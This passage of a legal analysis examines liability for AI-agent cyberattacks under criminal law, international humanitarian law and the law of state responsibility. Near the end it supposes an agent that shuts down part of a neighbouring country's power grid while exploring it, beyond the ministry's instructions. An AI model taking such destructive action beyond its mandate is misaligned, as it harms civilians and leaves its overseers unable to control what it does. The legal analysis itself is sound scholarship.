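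To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, offences for knowingly bypassing safeguards, and strict liability offences for developers. Strict liability would be easy to enforce, but it could punish someone who had taken every reasonable precaution. A new offence of recklessly running an agent would avoid that, but it would be harder to prove against a beginner, who could more plausibly claim not to have understood the risk. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessments as a defence against claims of recklessness, but the same documents could prove that a company knew about a risk.

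### Civilians who set a goal in wartime

Under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, enemy forces may deliberately attack civilians, including civilian hackers, only while those civilians are taking "a direct part in hostilities". Under influential but non-binding guidance published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause sufficiently serious harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against another.

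In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) argue that AI agents strain the second condition. A civilian's act can meet this condition either by causing the harm "in one causal step" or by forming an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that causes it. The latter covers everyone in the team behind a drone strike, including the people who collect data or relay orders. Financing or producing weapons doesn't meet the condition, even if the attack would have been impossible without it.

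The paper compares three hacktivists. One uses a model to help write an attack program and launches it personally, and another approves each step an agent proposes. Both participate directly. The third gives a group of agents the goal of attacking a military logistics company's network, starts them and walks away.

Saito and colleagues argue that the third hacktivist meets neither test. The agents make many decisions over hours or days before any harm occurs, so the harm doesn't follow in one step. No one else is running an operation that the hacktivist could be part of, and no concrete plan exists when the hacktivist gives the instruction. The law would then class the hacktivist with weapons researchers, even though the hacktivist deliberately launched an attack on a military target.

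The guidance treats laying a mine as direct participation even if the mine explodes much later, so delay alone isn't the problem. Saito and colleagues say the difference is that the person laying the mine has already decided what will set it off, while an agent decides later, using information it gathers itself. They therefore classify instructions by how much the person decides in advance.

| Level | What the person decides | What the system decides | Effect on the legal test |
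|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing important | Works normally |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The specific technique | Works normally |
| 3 | Target | The method | Open to dispute, but workable |
| 4 | A range of possible targets | Targets within it, and methods | Open to dispute, but workable |
| 5 | Only the objective | Targets, methods and steps | Breaks down |

The paper places the third hacktivist at level 5, but that person has already named the company to attack. Choosing which of the company's computers to target looks more like level 4, where the test is workable according to the paper. Another objection is that software adds no separate causal step, however many decisions it makes, because no other person intervenes. Saito and colleagues reply that this holds only when the software carries out decisions that a person has already made. The 2009 guidance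 doesn't settle the dispute because its examples don't include systems that plan their own attacks.

It is also unclear how long the hacktivist's participation would last. If it ended when the hacktivist started the agents, they would regain protection before the attack had done any harm. If it continued while the agents were running, enemy forces could lawfully target the hacktivist even if they were asleep. Either way, a government could prosecute the hacktivist for hacking under its own law.

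One proposal is for platforms to record how specific each instruction was. Its proponents acknowledge that this would miss hacktivists who run agents on their own computers.

### When a state is responsible

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, states are responsible for the conduct of their organs, including armies and intelligence services, even when officials exceed their orders. If an intelligence officer gives an AI agent a vague goal, the officer's use of the agent is the state's conduct, so the state would have difficulty avoiding responsibility by blaming the agent's choice of method.

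Private hackers are harder to connect to a state. Article 8 attributes their conduct to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the particular operations. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court didn't attribute their violations of humanitarian law to it. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted a looser standard of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court rejected that standard for state responsibility in 2007. Calling a group "state-sponsored", as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, therefore doesn't establish that the state is legally responsible for the group's acts.

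Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to find out how a neighbouring country protects its power grid. The contractor gives an agent the same goal, and the agent shuts down part of the grid while exploring it. The ministry's instructions did not include causing a blackout. Under the commission's commentary on Article 8, the ministry's responsibility for unauthorised conduct depends on whether that conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the ministry had effective control of the operation, it could be responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction. The commentary was written with human contractors in mind, so it does not directly address a harmful act that neither the ministry nor the contractor chose.

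A state may also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberattacks. The neighbouring country would also need evidence that officials knew about the attack, and this could be hard to find if the ministry had asked only for the results.
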